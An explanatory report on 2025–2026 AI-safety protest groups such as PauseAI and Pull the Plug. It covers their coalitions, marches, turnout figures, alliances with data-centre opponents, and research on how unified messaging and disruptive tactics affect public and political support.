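In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, Belgian politicians gave an issue more importance, moved closer to the protesters' position and were readier to act when the protesters shared one message. The researchers found no sign that this depended on the politicians' prior opinions. Politicians seem to treat a protest as evidence of what voters want, and that evidence is harder to interpret when the crowd has many different complaints.

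Wouters's later experiments found that unity also helped with the public, and so did diversity. In these studies, unity refers to the message and diversity to the people who carry it, so a crowd of nurses, students and programmers making the same demand has both.

Some AI groups try to unite people with different worries behind one demand. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the group is a big tent for people with all kinds of worries about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solution. PauseAI's 2026 campaign on jobs added new reasons for action and sought allies among unions, parents, students and health workers, but it still asked politicians for much the same thing, binding limits on frontier AI. Sloan's account suggests that a narrow demand can attract people as well as exclude them. He wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but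 came to this one because it had an objective that somebody could conceivably meet. He is only one marcher, and unusually well informed, so his reasons may not be typical.

This approach gets harder when people have different solutions in mind as well as different worries. At the London march, a musician told Transformer that he would license the legitimate uses of AI. He could march behind a call for a pause, but a pause on training new models would do nothing about the current uses he objects to. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab pointed out that climate groups disagree about much but share the goal of limiting global heating. She wondered whether AI groups could ever agree on a shared goal.

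### What happens when groups combine demands

A bundle of demands can poll worse than a single demand and still draw a bigger crowd. In an invented example, 70% of a town's adults support a pause in AI development and 55% support a binding citizens' assembly. The two percentages add up to 125%, so at least 25% of the adults must support both. At most 55% can, because only 55% support the assembly. If the two opinions were independent, the overlap would be 38.5%. Separate polls on each demand can't establish the actual figure, so a campaigner would need a poll that asks the same people both questions.

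Suppose 60 people in this town care enough about the pause to march for it, and 50 others care as much about the assembly. A march for the pause alone draws 60. A joint march draws 110 if nobody minds the other demand, and still draws 88 if a fifth of each group stays home in protest. Turnout depends on the few people who feel strongly about one demand, and they only have to tolerate the other.

The overlap doesn't limit support for a package, either. Someone who badly wants a pause and slightly dislikes assemblies may still vote for the two together. In a 2020 study of climate policy, Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked about 2,500 Americans to compare policy packages whose contents varied at random. Climate measures won more support when the package also contained affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee.

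The additions in that study were concrete benefits that many Americans already liked. A citizens' assembly doesn't provide housing or higher pay, so adding one may not raise support for a pause in the same way. Protection against losing one's job to AI would be a closer match. The participants were also judging policies in a survey, so their answers don't show which ones they would march for.

A protest group that combines several demands may therefore draw more people but send a less unified message, and politicians in the Belgian experiment responded to both size and unity. The larger protest in that experiment was about ten times the size of the smaller one, whereas an AI group that joins with another might only double its numbers. Nobody has tested whether doubling a small march makes up for a loss of unity.

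### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that no demand will suit a mass movement for long, whether the movement makes one demand or several. People join for a specific demand and feel betrayed when the leaders change it, but the useful demands in AI policy change as the technology does. For example, a limit on the computing power used in training matters less if developers get better results by using more computing power when the model answers. He cites a pause at the level of GPT-4 as a demand that would already be unworkable.

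PauseAI's own history partly supports him. In October 2024 its proposal named GPT-4 and set numerical thresholds for what counted as more powerful. That request went out of date, and by February 2025 PauseAI (2025) was asking for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", with no model named in the headline. But the group replaced the request within months and kept its name and basic demand, so a movement can update the details if its slogan is general enough. The new wording is harder to check, however, because "most powerful" is less precise than a number.

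Leicht also argues that a movement would have no way to see whether it was winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the figures to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure a reduction in extinction risk that way. Some apparent victories could even be harmful, for example if a company stopped releasing its best models and used them only internally.

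He expects other causes to take over as a result. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and a movement needs these people in order to grow. Politicians could then satisfy the crowd with popular regulation that does little about the most serious risks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer he had a similar fear, and mentioned the argument over data centres' water use.

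Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy. He thinks the AI safety movement has no goal of that size, and that a coalition with such mixed motives is hard to redirect afterwards. His first point fits requests for transparency rules better than it fits a pause, which is about as large and simple a goal as leaving the EU. But supporters of a pause could fight over when to end it, as people who had agreed on leaving the EU fought for years over what leaving meant.

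Leicht's last objection is about credibility. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so partly because the public opposition looked genuine. If funders had been building a movement beforehand, supporters of the ban could have dismissed that opposition as manufactured. He does not object to citizens who take up the issue by themselves.

### The replies

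Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* includes several views on this choice. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will deal with AI in any case, and that organised groups will shape the law without people who worry about extinction if those people stay out of ordinary politics. John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk for a general audience, says that campaigners have to start from what people already care about, such as their children or a nearby data centre. He thinks that those who refuse are making no progress.

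The article also criticises narrow demands. The writer doubts that many people will rally for a conditional promise from chief executives, because the demand is hedged. The San Francisco march in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. This turnout is hard to attribute to the wording, since marches with broader demands have been small too.

Holly Elmore defends simplifying the message. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, she and Rob Miles discuss how little fits on a placard, and Miles recalls that his own said only "Careful Now". An activist has a few seconds of a stranger's attention, which is enough for "Pause AI" to get the main idea across. A short slogan does no harm if the group has a fuller proposal that its representatives can explain.

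None of these replies shows that a movement can stay focused on extinction once it has grown. McCoy and Sherman mostly argue that the alternative is worse, and Leicht concedes he has no solution to the gap between insiders and everyone else. Neither side has tested its claims on an AI movement.

Leicht would prefer small organisations, each speaking for one group on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Artists could campaign on copyright and unions on jobs. Such groups are hard to capture, and their demands are narrow enough for a legislature to grant. But artists who win payment for their work may well stop campaigning, even though the companies are still training larger models.

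## How coalitions between AI protest groups form

Artists, trade unionists and people who fear extinction can march together as a coalition without joining the same organisation or giving up their own aims. The political scientists Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy, who studied the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, distinguished event coalitions, which groups form for a single protest, from enduring coalitions, in which chosen partners cooperate for a long time. Partners in an event coalition mainly have to agree on a date, a route and a list of speakers. Those in an enduring coalition also have to decide who speaks for it, how to share money, and what to do when one partner adopts a tactic the others dislike.

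In a 2017 review of research on coalitions, the sociologists Nella Van Dyke and Bryan Amos found that groups join forces more easily when their members already know each other, their beliefs are compatible and they have money or staff to spare. People who belong to both groups are especially useful because they can vouch for each to the other. A shared threat also helps. In an earlier study of student protest at nine American colleges between 1930 and 1990, Van Dyke found that threats to many kinds of people brought different movements together, while local threats mostly united groups within one movement.

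However, a threat may not hold a coalition together for long. In a 1986 study of the American abortion-rights movement, Suzanne Staggenborg found that groups cooperated when they faced an exceptional threat or opportunity. Once the urgency passed, they argued over ideology and competed for money and members.

All this research concerns other movements. AI worries illustrators, programmers and villagers near planned data centres, so it seems like a threat that could unite very different people, though they don't all agree on what the threat is. Personal ties can also lead to rival groups instead of coalitions. For example, UnHerd reports that the founders of Stop AI met through PauseAI.

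### Extinction risk and present harms

People who worry about AI were divided long before any of them protested. Some researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs, credit and policing. Others work on the risk that a future system escapes human control. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development in 2023, some of its harshest critics were researchers who study existing harms, though they also wanted AI companies regulated.

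*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out the complaints that researchers on present harms and people worried about extinction make about each other. The researchers on present harms think the extinction camp has little evidence. They accuse it of inventing probabilities for catastrophes and believing companies' exaggerated claims about their products. They also point out that its members are mostly highly educated, well-off white men, who are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first. They resent the money, students and official attention that extinction risk attracts. Some of them damaged their careers by raising concerns about bias, and have watched the companies that penalised them start talking about extinction.

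Members of the extinction camp complain in turn that critics call them alarmists or cultists instead of answering their arguments. They think these critics ignore both how quickly AI is improving and the lack of any known way to make a very capable system share human goals. If they are right, working only on biased algorithms would leave the larger danger unaddressed.

Much of this stems from a disagreement about probability. Someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is close to impossible will see money spent on preventing it as wasted, and may doubt that the people spending it are sincere. Yet Bristow and colleagues also found that both sides think technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously, blame competition between the companies, and support many of the same regulations. The researchers warn that dividing people into two camps is a caricature, because many hold views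 from both or from neither.

Protesters may find it easier to cooperate than researchers do. Researchers compete for grants and jobs, so more money for one problem can mean less for the other, whereas a protester who is worried about both can campaign on both. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that the two sides needed to come together to have an impact.

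### The London march of 28 February 2026

Pull the Plug marched through London with PauseAI UK the month after it launched. PauseAI billed the event on its sign-up page as the first coalition march of AI activist groups. Several smaller partners took part, including Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies; Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on large technology companies to pay for mental health programmes; and Black Sox, which campaigns for equity for Africa and the Global South. Global Action Plan, an environmental group that coordinated several protests against data centres that weekend, also supported the organisers.

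The partners kept their demands separate. PauseAI asked chief executives to back a pause in principle, with independent auditors to check it, and Pull the Plug called for citizens' assemblies. Each group had its own sign-up page listing only its own demand, so someone who signed up through one page could have arrived without knowing what the other group wanted. Joseph Miller had set it up this way to keep PauseAI's message focused on the risks of future AI.

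Their joint demands were much vaguer. According to MLex, their joint statement called for AI to be "made safe, and democratically controlled by the public", and then put the pause and the assemblies side by side. PauseAI could read "made safe" as its own demand, and Pull the Plug could do the same with "democratically controlled by the public". This made the statement easy to agree on, but a minister who wanted to satisfy the marchers would have little idea where to start.

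The march began outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road and went past Meta, Google DeepMind and Google around King's Cross, with speeches at each stop. It peaked at about 300 people. One Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands" of marchers, but no other account gives a number close to that.

PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, but other speakers had quite different subjects. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a £1.5 billion case against Apple over its app store, spoke about the power of large technology companies and hardly mentioned AI. According to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, told the crowd that about 140 new data centres had asked for 50 gigawatts of electricity, more than the 45 gigawatts that Britain used at its peak on the coldest day of that February.

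The crowd was just as mixed. Transformer's writer met three authors and illustrators of picture books, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that accused AI of theft. Many people brought up data centres and water. One man with a master's degree in computational intelligence doubted that AI was dangerous yet, but his main fear was still extinction. The people the writer asked hadn't followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had dominated the week's headlines, though he had expected everyone to be talking about it. The march had evidently drawn people who don't read AI news every day.

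The day ended in a church in Bloomsbury, where Assemble ran a small version of a citizens' assembly. Dozens of people discussed their fears in small groups and worked on a strategy that Pull the Plug would promote over the following months. The programme suited both main partners because PauseAI held its rally outside the offices of the companies it wanted to influence, and Pull the Plug could show people what an assembly was like.

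In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a marcher who writes as sayyesdono complained that the speakers had hyped AI as a transformative technology, and called this "the worst possible popular front". Sayyesdono had just marched with the extinction camp, but was repeating an old complaint about it.

### Separate marches by November

The two groups do not seem to have built a lasting coalition. After the February march, PauseAI UK planned its own protest, to be at least twice as large. In September it demonstrated outside Downing Street, and *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) describes this as a PauseAI event and mentions no partners. On 21 November, protesters marched from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, and *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (Anews, 2026) names only PauseAI UK as the organiser. The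 placards it quotes are mostly about extinction and artificial general intelligence, and the three marchers whom Yeni Şafak quotes all feared extinction or a loss of control.

Pull the Plug scheduled its own march for Saturday 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI UK's November march and also starting outside the BBC. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lets people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, and does not mention PauseAI. Groups that still planned their events together would be unlikely to hold separate marches from the same place two weeks apart, so reporters probably named only PauseAI UK in November because it had organised that march alone.

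Neither the press reports nor Pull the Plug's page explains the separation, but one likely reason is the groups' tactics. By October, Pull the Plug was interrupting conferences and industry dinners. A Guardian report republished by Formosa Deportiva describes one of these disruptions, along with road blockades that one of the activists had joined as a climate protester. It then quotes Maxime Fournes of PauseAI, who called this kind of direct action "extremely counterproductive" and thought it would give AI companies a chance to portray the whole movement as criminal. If PauseAI shares his view, it has good reason not to appear with Pull the Plug on posters.

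PauseAI UK also needed partners less than it had in February. Its own largest protest before February had been small, and a joint march was a quick way to get a bigger crowd. After sign-ups surged in September, it could bring out hundreds of people on its own. More money and volunteers help a group take part in a coalition, but they also let it manage without one. The abortion-rights groups Staggenborg studied drifted apart when the threat receded, but the AI groups seem to have done so while alarm about AI was rising.

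The groups' different fears explain less than they would have in February. One of the Pull the Plug activists at the October dinner had joined because of catastrophic risks. Another interrupted a London conference in September to say that people were frightened by a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years and by data centres causing drought, according to the Turkish news report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*. Pull the Plug began with present harms but had started to talk about extinction as well, so its concerns were becoming more like PauseAI's even though their tactics were diverging.

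The groups could still hold another joint march. People can go to both groups' events, and event coalitions can re-form quickly when the organisers already know each other.

### Local opposition to data centres

AI campaigners could find many more allies among people who don't want a data centre built near their homes. ZNetwork reports that in a national Gallup poll earlier in 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, 48% of them strongly, compared with 53% who opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents opposed the data centre. People most often gave environmental reasons, such as water, energy and noise, and objected that nobody had asked the community.

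Many opponents of data centres have organised. More than 500 organisations from 47 states have joined the Stop Data Centers Coalition. Seattle became the largest American city to adopt a moratorium on new data centres after residents sent more than 96,000 emails to the city council. The New York State Assembly passed a bill for what could be the first statewide moratorium. In Scotland, where developers plan at least 21 data centres, a rural conservation charity's list of supporters grew from 400 to 4,000.

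Opponents of a data centre in the Dutch town of Zeewolde won one of the clearest victories. Meta proposed the centre in 2021, and it would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town's 22,000 people. Farmers, other residents and Extinction Rebellion activists campaigned against it together. They put up posters and collected signatures, and twenty activists occupied the public hall of the council building. The council approved the project anyway. But the national government soon halted new data centres of that size, a party opposed to the project won control of the council, and the Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up the project in July 2022.

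A moratorium can also lapse. In 2021 the company that runs Ireland's electricity grid stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin because it feared blackouts. Campaigners had wanted a moratorium, but parliament had not voted for this one, so they had no law to defend when it ended in December 2025. The ZNetwork article is sympathetic to the campaigns and asks for money for them, so it may cover victories more than defeats.

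It is much less clear whether these people would back a pause in AI development. Gallup asked about a data centre in the respondent's own area, and someone can oppose that while accepting one elsewhere. Companies can also answer many local objections without slowing AI. In Uruguay, a planned Google data centre alarmed campaigners, and Google went ahead after agreeing to make the building smaller and cool it without water. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, residents defeated a data centre and the city began planning a park on the site instead, which left those residents with no further reason to think about how companies train AI.

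Some opponents of data centres may well also come to support a pause in AI development. People who object to a company's secrecy, or to having no say, could make the same complaint about the models it trains. In December 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building AI data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology, a reason close to PauseAI's own. A campaigner could find out how many opponents think this way by asking them to imagine a data centre that used no local water and left their electricity bills unchanged. Those who still wanted to stop it would be much more promising allies for a pause.

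AI risk protesters and data centre opponents could help each other even if they never agreed. Each blocked data centre makes training larger models slower or more expensive, whatever the protesters' reasons. But the effect on frontier AI is small if the company builds in the next county or abroad, which a town council can't prevent.

### Unions, artists and environmental groups

Cooperation with unions is still small and local. In Pittsburgh, a group campaigning for a US-China treaty on AI has recruited two unions with about 1,000 members each, as well as the Pitt Democrats and a university effective altruism chapter. Pull the Plug has invited unions to march as a bloc, but this doesn't show that any have agreed. Most of the artists at the February march seem to have come as individuals. A union can bring members, money and organising experience, but it has to represent people who use AI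 at work and may want to keep using it.

Environmental organisations have cooperated more with each other than with the protest groups. Low (2026), in *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, interviewed staff at such organisations and analysed eight of their publications on AI. More than 130 organisations had signed one of these, a joint statement with 15 demands for keeping AI within environmental limits. The staff working on AI wanted partners to make practical compromises rather than wait for full agreement, and they worried that the industry would divide them.

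Some of these organisations would still be awkward partners in a campaign for a pause. The Swedish branch of the World Wildlife Fund, for example, has published a report with an AI organisation on how AI could speed up the move to a greener economy. An environmental group can want data centres to use less energy and also want better AI for climate research. Extinction Rebellion looks closer to the AI protesters. Its volunteer at the February march thought the march's message fitted her movement's demands, including its call for citizens' assemblies.

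Conservatives and religious groups have mostly joined in through American disputes over data centres and an open letter. In the data centre disputes, church groups and local businesses oppose projects alongside environmentalists, and conservatives and progressives make the same case at the same council meetings. The open letter, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed it, as did several religious leaders and Susan Rice, who had worked for three Democratic presidents. Their signatures show that the demand can appeal to both left and right, but signing a letter takes much less commitment than organising a march with political opponents.

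### The case for joining and the case for staying separate

Alex McCoy of Humans First argues that people who worry about AI safety will never match the industry's money and political influence by persuasion alone, so they need allies with power of their own, such as workers, customers and voters. He also thinks the people AI has already harmed will fight hardest. Transformer adds that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so the issue may need a coalition of other causes to get onto the agenda.

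Staying separate doesn't entirely protect a group's reputation. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it is easy to confuse the groups that warn about AI, even though those that want regulation are very different from those that want to destroy technology by force. PauseAI can refuse to work with a more disruptive group and still get blamed for that group's actions. A coalition might give PauseAI some influence over the other group's conduct, but a joint march would make the association much more visible.

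The best argument for staying separate is that a speech about app stores or copyright uses up attention without helping the public understand the risk from advanced AI. Some people in AI safety think the hardest part of their work is getting others to understand that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, and that nobody knows how to control such systems. A pause would need drastic measures, such as an agreement with China, and politicians will take them only if they understand why they are needed. Others also distrust the partner's demand for a citizens' assembly. They fear it would decide badly, because much of the public has been wrong about vaccines and nuclear power. Supporters reply that assembly members hear from experts before they decide.

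Leicht's warning that other causes would take over applies mainly to lasting coalitions rather than single events. A shared march takes one afternoon, and the February partners kept their own names, demands and sign-up lists. A permanent alliance would need a common message, and the larger partners would presumably have the most say in it. If PauseAI joined the opponents of data centres on those terms, it would be a very small part of a movement about water and electricity.

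### Becoming one party's cause

A coalition can also tie a movement to one side of politics. PauseAI UK tries to avoid this by campaigning on a single issue and using politically neutral language. Pull the Plug's choice of blocs for its December march would look left-wing to many British voters, even though the group's demand for an assembly isn't tied to any party. Extinction Rebellion also describes itself as non-partisan, but after the February march it joined one that linked climate, racial and migrant justice. A conservative who feared superintelligence might feel out of place at that march or the December one.

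In the United States, the most prominent politicians calling for limits on AI development have been on the left. Sanders met the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in February 2026 and proposed a ban on superintelligence later that year, while President Trump said he wanted AI companies to police themselves. But suspicion of effective altruists, who have funded much of the work on AI safety, doesn't divide strictly along party lines. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley saw them as close to the Democratic left, while people on the left in Washington thought they were "the devil".

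The American movement against the Iraq war shrank after Barack Obama won the White House, although the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed more than 5,000 people at antiwar demonstrations between 2007 and 2009. They found that many Democrats had joined partly out of opposition to a Republican president and stopped coming once Obama had won. An AI movement that grew mainly out of hostility to Trump could lose its protesters in the same way when he left office, regardless of what AI companies were doing.

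PauseAI's demand for a treaty makes this risk more serious. The US Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. PauseAI therefore needs supporters in both parties, whereas a group that wants a new law might get it from one party with a majority.

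## How demonstrations are staged and how tactics affect opinion

A protest's target determines much of its route and sometimes its date. Two of the biggest AI protests of 2026 had different targets. On Saturday 11 July, Stop the AI Race marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to urge their chief executives to promise a conditional pause. On Saturday 21 November, PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street, where the British prime minister works, to urge the government to act.

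### Target and date

Stop the AI Race changed the date and route of its San Francisco march. In an early notice, the group announced the march for 27 June, with a route from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI that ended in a park, and warned that the route might depend on turnout. The march took place two weeks later, started at OpenAI and went to Google DeepMind instead of xAI. The new route fitted the group's demand better, since the demand was addressed to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

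Most people can come on a Saturday, but the offices are nearly empty. In September, the same group chose a Thursday instead, when the people it wanted to reach were in town. It marched on the last day of Dreamforce, a software conference that brought about 43,000 people to the city and had Sam Altman and Dario Amodei among its speakers. Few supporters came; Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd at about two dozen.

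Groups also time protests to political events. In May 2024, PauseAI protested in 14 cities in the week before an AI summit in Seoul. About 20 people came to the London protest, held on a Monday outside the government's science department, according to ReadWrite (2024).

### Permission, route and stewards

In England, organisers of a march don't need a permit, but they normally have to give the police at least six days' written notice of the date, time and route, along with their names and addresses. The police can then set conditions. American cities can require a permit for a march in the road, though usually not for one that keeps to the pavement and obeys the traffic lights.

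The July marchers walked in the road. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal on LessWrong, promised that the march would be fully legal and that police would escort it throughout, partly to reassure first-time protesters who worried about trouble.

The march lasted about three hours and stopped for speeches at all three offices. Between stops, it crossed a drawbridge and passed a baseball stadium during a game. Hindustan Times reported that people watched from restaurant patios and balconies, and that many filmed the march on their phones. Nobody asked the baseball fans for their views, but Sloan thought most of them would agree with the marchers more than with the AI companies.

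The London march went from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, about a mile and a half through some of the city's busiest streets. Shoppers and tourists see a march like this whether or not they care about AI. A march between company offices reaches fewer people by chance, but photographs of it can show more clearly what the protest is about. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), a report from the July march, shows protesters holding a giant orange "PAUSE AI" banner under the glass bridge at OpenAI's headquarters.

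Marches of this size also need stewards, volunteers who keep the crowd together at crossings, talk to the police and deal with anyone who turns aggressive. Stewards matter more to a group whose reputation depends on obeying the law, because one scuffle could dominate the news coverage. Stewards have much less control over what people shout or write on their signs.

### Speakers, placards and the crowd

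Organisers choose speakers partly to show that serious people share their concern. Trazzi listed Nate Soares, who heads a research institute on AI risk, and Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, among the participants in the March protest in San Francisco. A professor's presence makes it harder to dismiss a protest as a gathering of cranks, although passers-by rarely know who is speaking.

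For the July march, organisers and supporters also tried to recruit employees of the AI companies. The LessWrong appeal argued that an engineer who builds these systems and still asks for a slowdown is more credible than a nurse or an artist who asks for the same thing. Among the reasons such people might stay at home, it discussed fear for their jobs, pointing to California laws that protect employees' political activity but admitting that some risk remained. It suggested that colleagues make the same kind of conditional promise the march was asking of chief executives, agreeing to come only if enough others did, so that no one person would stand out.

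The appeal also warned these employees that they might hear chants they disliked, including calls for them to quit. Such chants may please committed activists but put off the insiders whom the organisers had worked hardest to attract. Some people from the industry came anyway, as did students and long-time residents. There was a marching band, and Sloan found the mood goofy and polite.

The London placards were closer to a single message. Anews quotes "Just don't build AGI" and "AI is an extinction threat". Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*, a Russian regional news report based on an account by a correspondent for the state news agency TASS, quotes "Pause AI" and, roughly, "If you can't steer, don't race". One marcher told TASS that the world had banned the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and should now ban superintelligence.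 Reporters choose which signs to quote, so the crowd may have been more varied. But a march with one main organiser and one subject should look united more easily than the coalition march in February did.

### After the march

A march can also recruit volunteers for other work. PauseAI UK tries to start recruiting them before the protest. *One year of PauseAI UK* explains that people sign up more readily for a conference or talk than for a protest, so the group holds one at about the same time as a protest and asks everyone who registers to attend both. Afterwards it directs volunteers to an online platform that lists small tasks to start with and larger projects to move on to.

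Pull the Plug prepared its December march in a similar way. Its sign-up form collects people's postcodes, permission to contact them again, and the kind of work they would like to do, such as outreach, filming or fundraising. In *Let People Control AI*, the group invites people to make placards together three days before the march, to book a bus from their own town for whatever they can afford, and to stay for an assembly afterwards. People who have made placards together have a better reason to come back than people who marched alone, which fits McAdam's finding about personal ties.

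None of the groups has published how many first-time marchers come to a second event, which would be a better measure of the movement's growth than the size of any one crowd. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* that social media lets movements gather huge crowds quickly without building the organisation that older movements needed to reach that size. The AI groups have never had a huge crowd, but the September surge in sign-ups could cause a similar problem on a smaller scale if their support grows faster than their organisation.

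### How many people came

Attendance counts come from organisers, reporters and participants, who often disagree. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, a participant's account of the March protest in San Francisco, gives rough figures that add up to about 150, whereas Trazzi claimed nearly 200.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, outside Google DeepMind | 2 | Joseph Miller, one of the two, quoted by Foot |
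| 13 May 2024 | London | About 20 | ReadWrite |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak | Miller, in *One year of PauseAI UK* |
| 28 February 2026 | London | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| 28 February 2026 | London | 500 over the whole day | Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, quoted by Financial Express |
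| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | A participant, in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle, cited by Hindustan Times |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | About 400 | Financial Express |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 21 November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" | Anews |
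| 21 November 2026 | London | About 1,000 | A TASS correspondent, cited by Подмосковье сегодня |

The February figures differ at least partly because Miller counts the most people present at one time, while Pull the Plug's total includes the assembly afterwards and people who came for only part of the day. Miller also acknowledges that the crowd was too big to see all at once from Miller's position, so even 300 is a rough number.

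London's protests clearly grew between 2024 and early 2026. Attendance rose from 20 to 300 in 21 months, doubling about every five and a half months. If only half of the 300 came because of PauseAI, the doubling time was about seven months. Neither figure is a reliable growth rate, because both depend on two rough counts.

It is unclear whether the growth continued at the November march. If turnout had kept doubling every seven months, February's 300 marchers would have become about 710. PauseAI UK wanted at least 600. "Hundreds" fits both figures, but also a crowd no bigger than February's. The TASS estimate would mean that the group easily beat its target, but it is uncorroborated, and Russian state media are not a dependable source on protests in Britain.

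Turnout in San Francisco rose between March and July, then fell sharply in September, the same month Jacob Coxon's warning brought PauseAI a record number of volunteers. Public alarm was greater than in July, but the march was less than an eighth of the size, even using the lower July count. The weekday timing probably explains much of the drop. The organisers may also have had less time to prepare, as Miller did before his smaller protest in February 2025.

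Sign-ups are a poor guide to turnout. Foot reported in September that tens of thousands of people had joined PauseAI's campaign within days. Even if the TASS estimate is right, only a small fraction of that number marched in London two months later. Some who joined may live elsewhere, and others may have thought they were only adding their names to a list.

### Blockades and hunger strikes

Some activists think legal marches are too easy to ignore. In 2024, PauseAI's volunteers discussed whether sit-ins would be too disruptive, and one answered "Probably not", according to ReadWrite. The group's leaders ruled out such tactics for the time being. One leader said they wanted PauseAI to be the moderate base for other organisations, and another did not want to lead a movement that broke the law.

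Members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested some of them. A blockade like this delays employees for an hour or so but doesn't stop training runs, which happen in data centres elsewhere. The protesters mainly want to get attention and to show that they are willing to accept consequences such as arrest.

The arrests led to a trial, which gave the group another chance to be heard. In November 2025, someone from the public defender's office representing the activists served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event in San Francisco. The subpoena could have required him to testify, and news of it reached far more people than had seen the blockades. Stop AI soon lost one of its founders in a violent dispute, which gave reporters a very different story about the group.

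The hunger strikes of September 2025 imposed hardship only on the protesters. Futurism reports that Guido Reichstadter, another of Stop AI's founders, went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Trazzi's strike outside Google DeepMind lasted a week.

A hunger strike doesn't block anyone's way to work, so it avoids the most common complaint about disruptive protest. It is still extreme, and people may see it as brave, manipulative or a sign that the person needs help. It also needs only one or two people, which suits a movement that struggles to draw large crowds. But a company can usually wait until the protester gives up or collapses.

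### Tests of disruptive tactics

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested whether extreme protest harms the movements that use it. They defined extreme actions as those that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. In six experiments, participants learned about protesters who either behaved moderately or took more extreme action, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion.

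"The Activist's Dilemma" reports six experiments, in all of which participants supported a movement less when its tactics were more extreme. In five of the six, they also supported its cause less. Participants' earlier views on the issue made little difference to these effects. They tended to see the extreme actions as immoral and felt they had less in common with the protesters. The dilemma is that extreme actions also attract attention, which moderate protests often fail to do.

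Real campaigns have not always produced this loss of support. In April 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked oil depots and refineries. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* reports the results of three national surveys commissioned by Social Change Lab, each of about 2,000 people. One took place before the protests, one during them and one after most of them had taken place. 18% of people supported the protests and 56% opposed them, but average support for the group's policies went from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

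The share of people who said they were likely to take some form of climate action rose from 8.7% to 11.3%. The rise was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

Extinction Rebellion's protests of April 2019 were much larger. Thousands of people blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) followed a panel of 832 people before, during and after the protests, and found that concern about the environment increased. The BBC also broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change that month, and Greta Thunberg visited Parliament, so these events could have contributed to the increase.

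Kenward and Brick also ran an experiment with 1,441 people to isolate the effect of the protests. Some saw a BBC report, a Daily Mail article or a video by the activists, and others saw nothing. The BBC report and the activists' video raised support for environmental activism, while the Mail article lowered it. Only the activists' video made people more dissatisfied with the government. Kenward had taken part in the protests, and Extinction Rebellion had arranged the data collection. However, he and Brick, an outside adviser, registered their main analyses in advance and made the data public.

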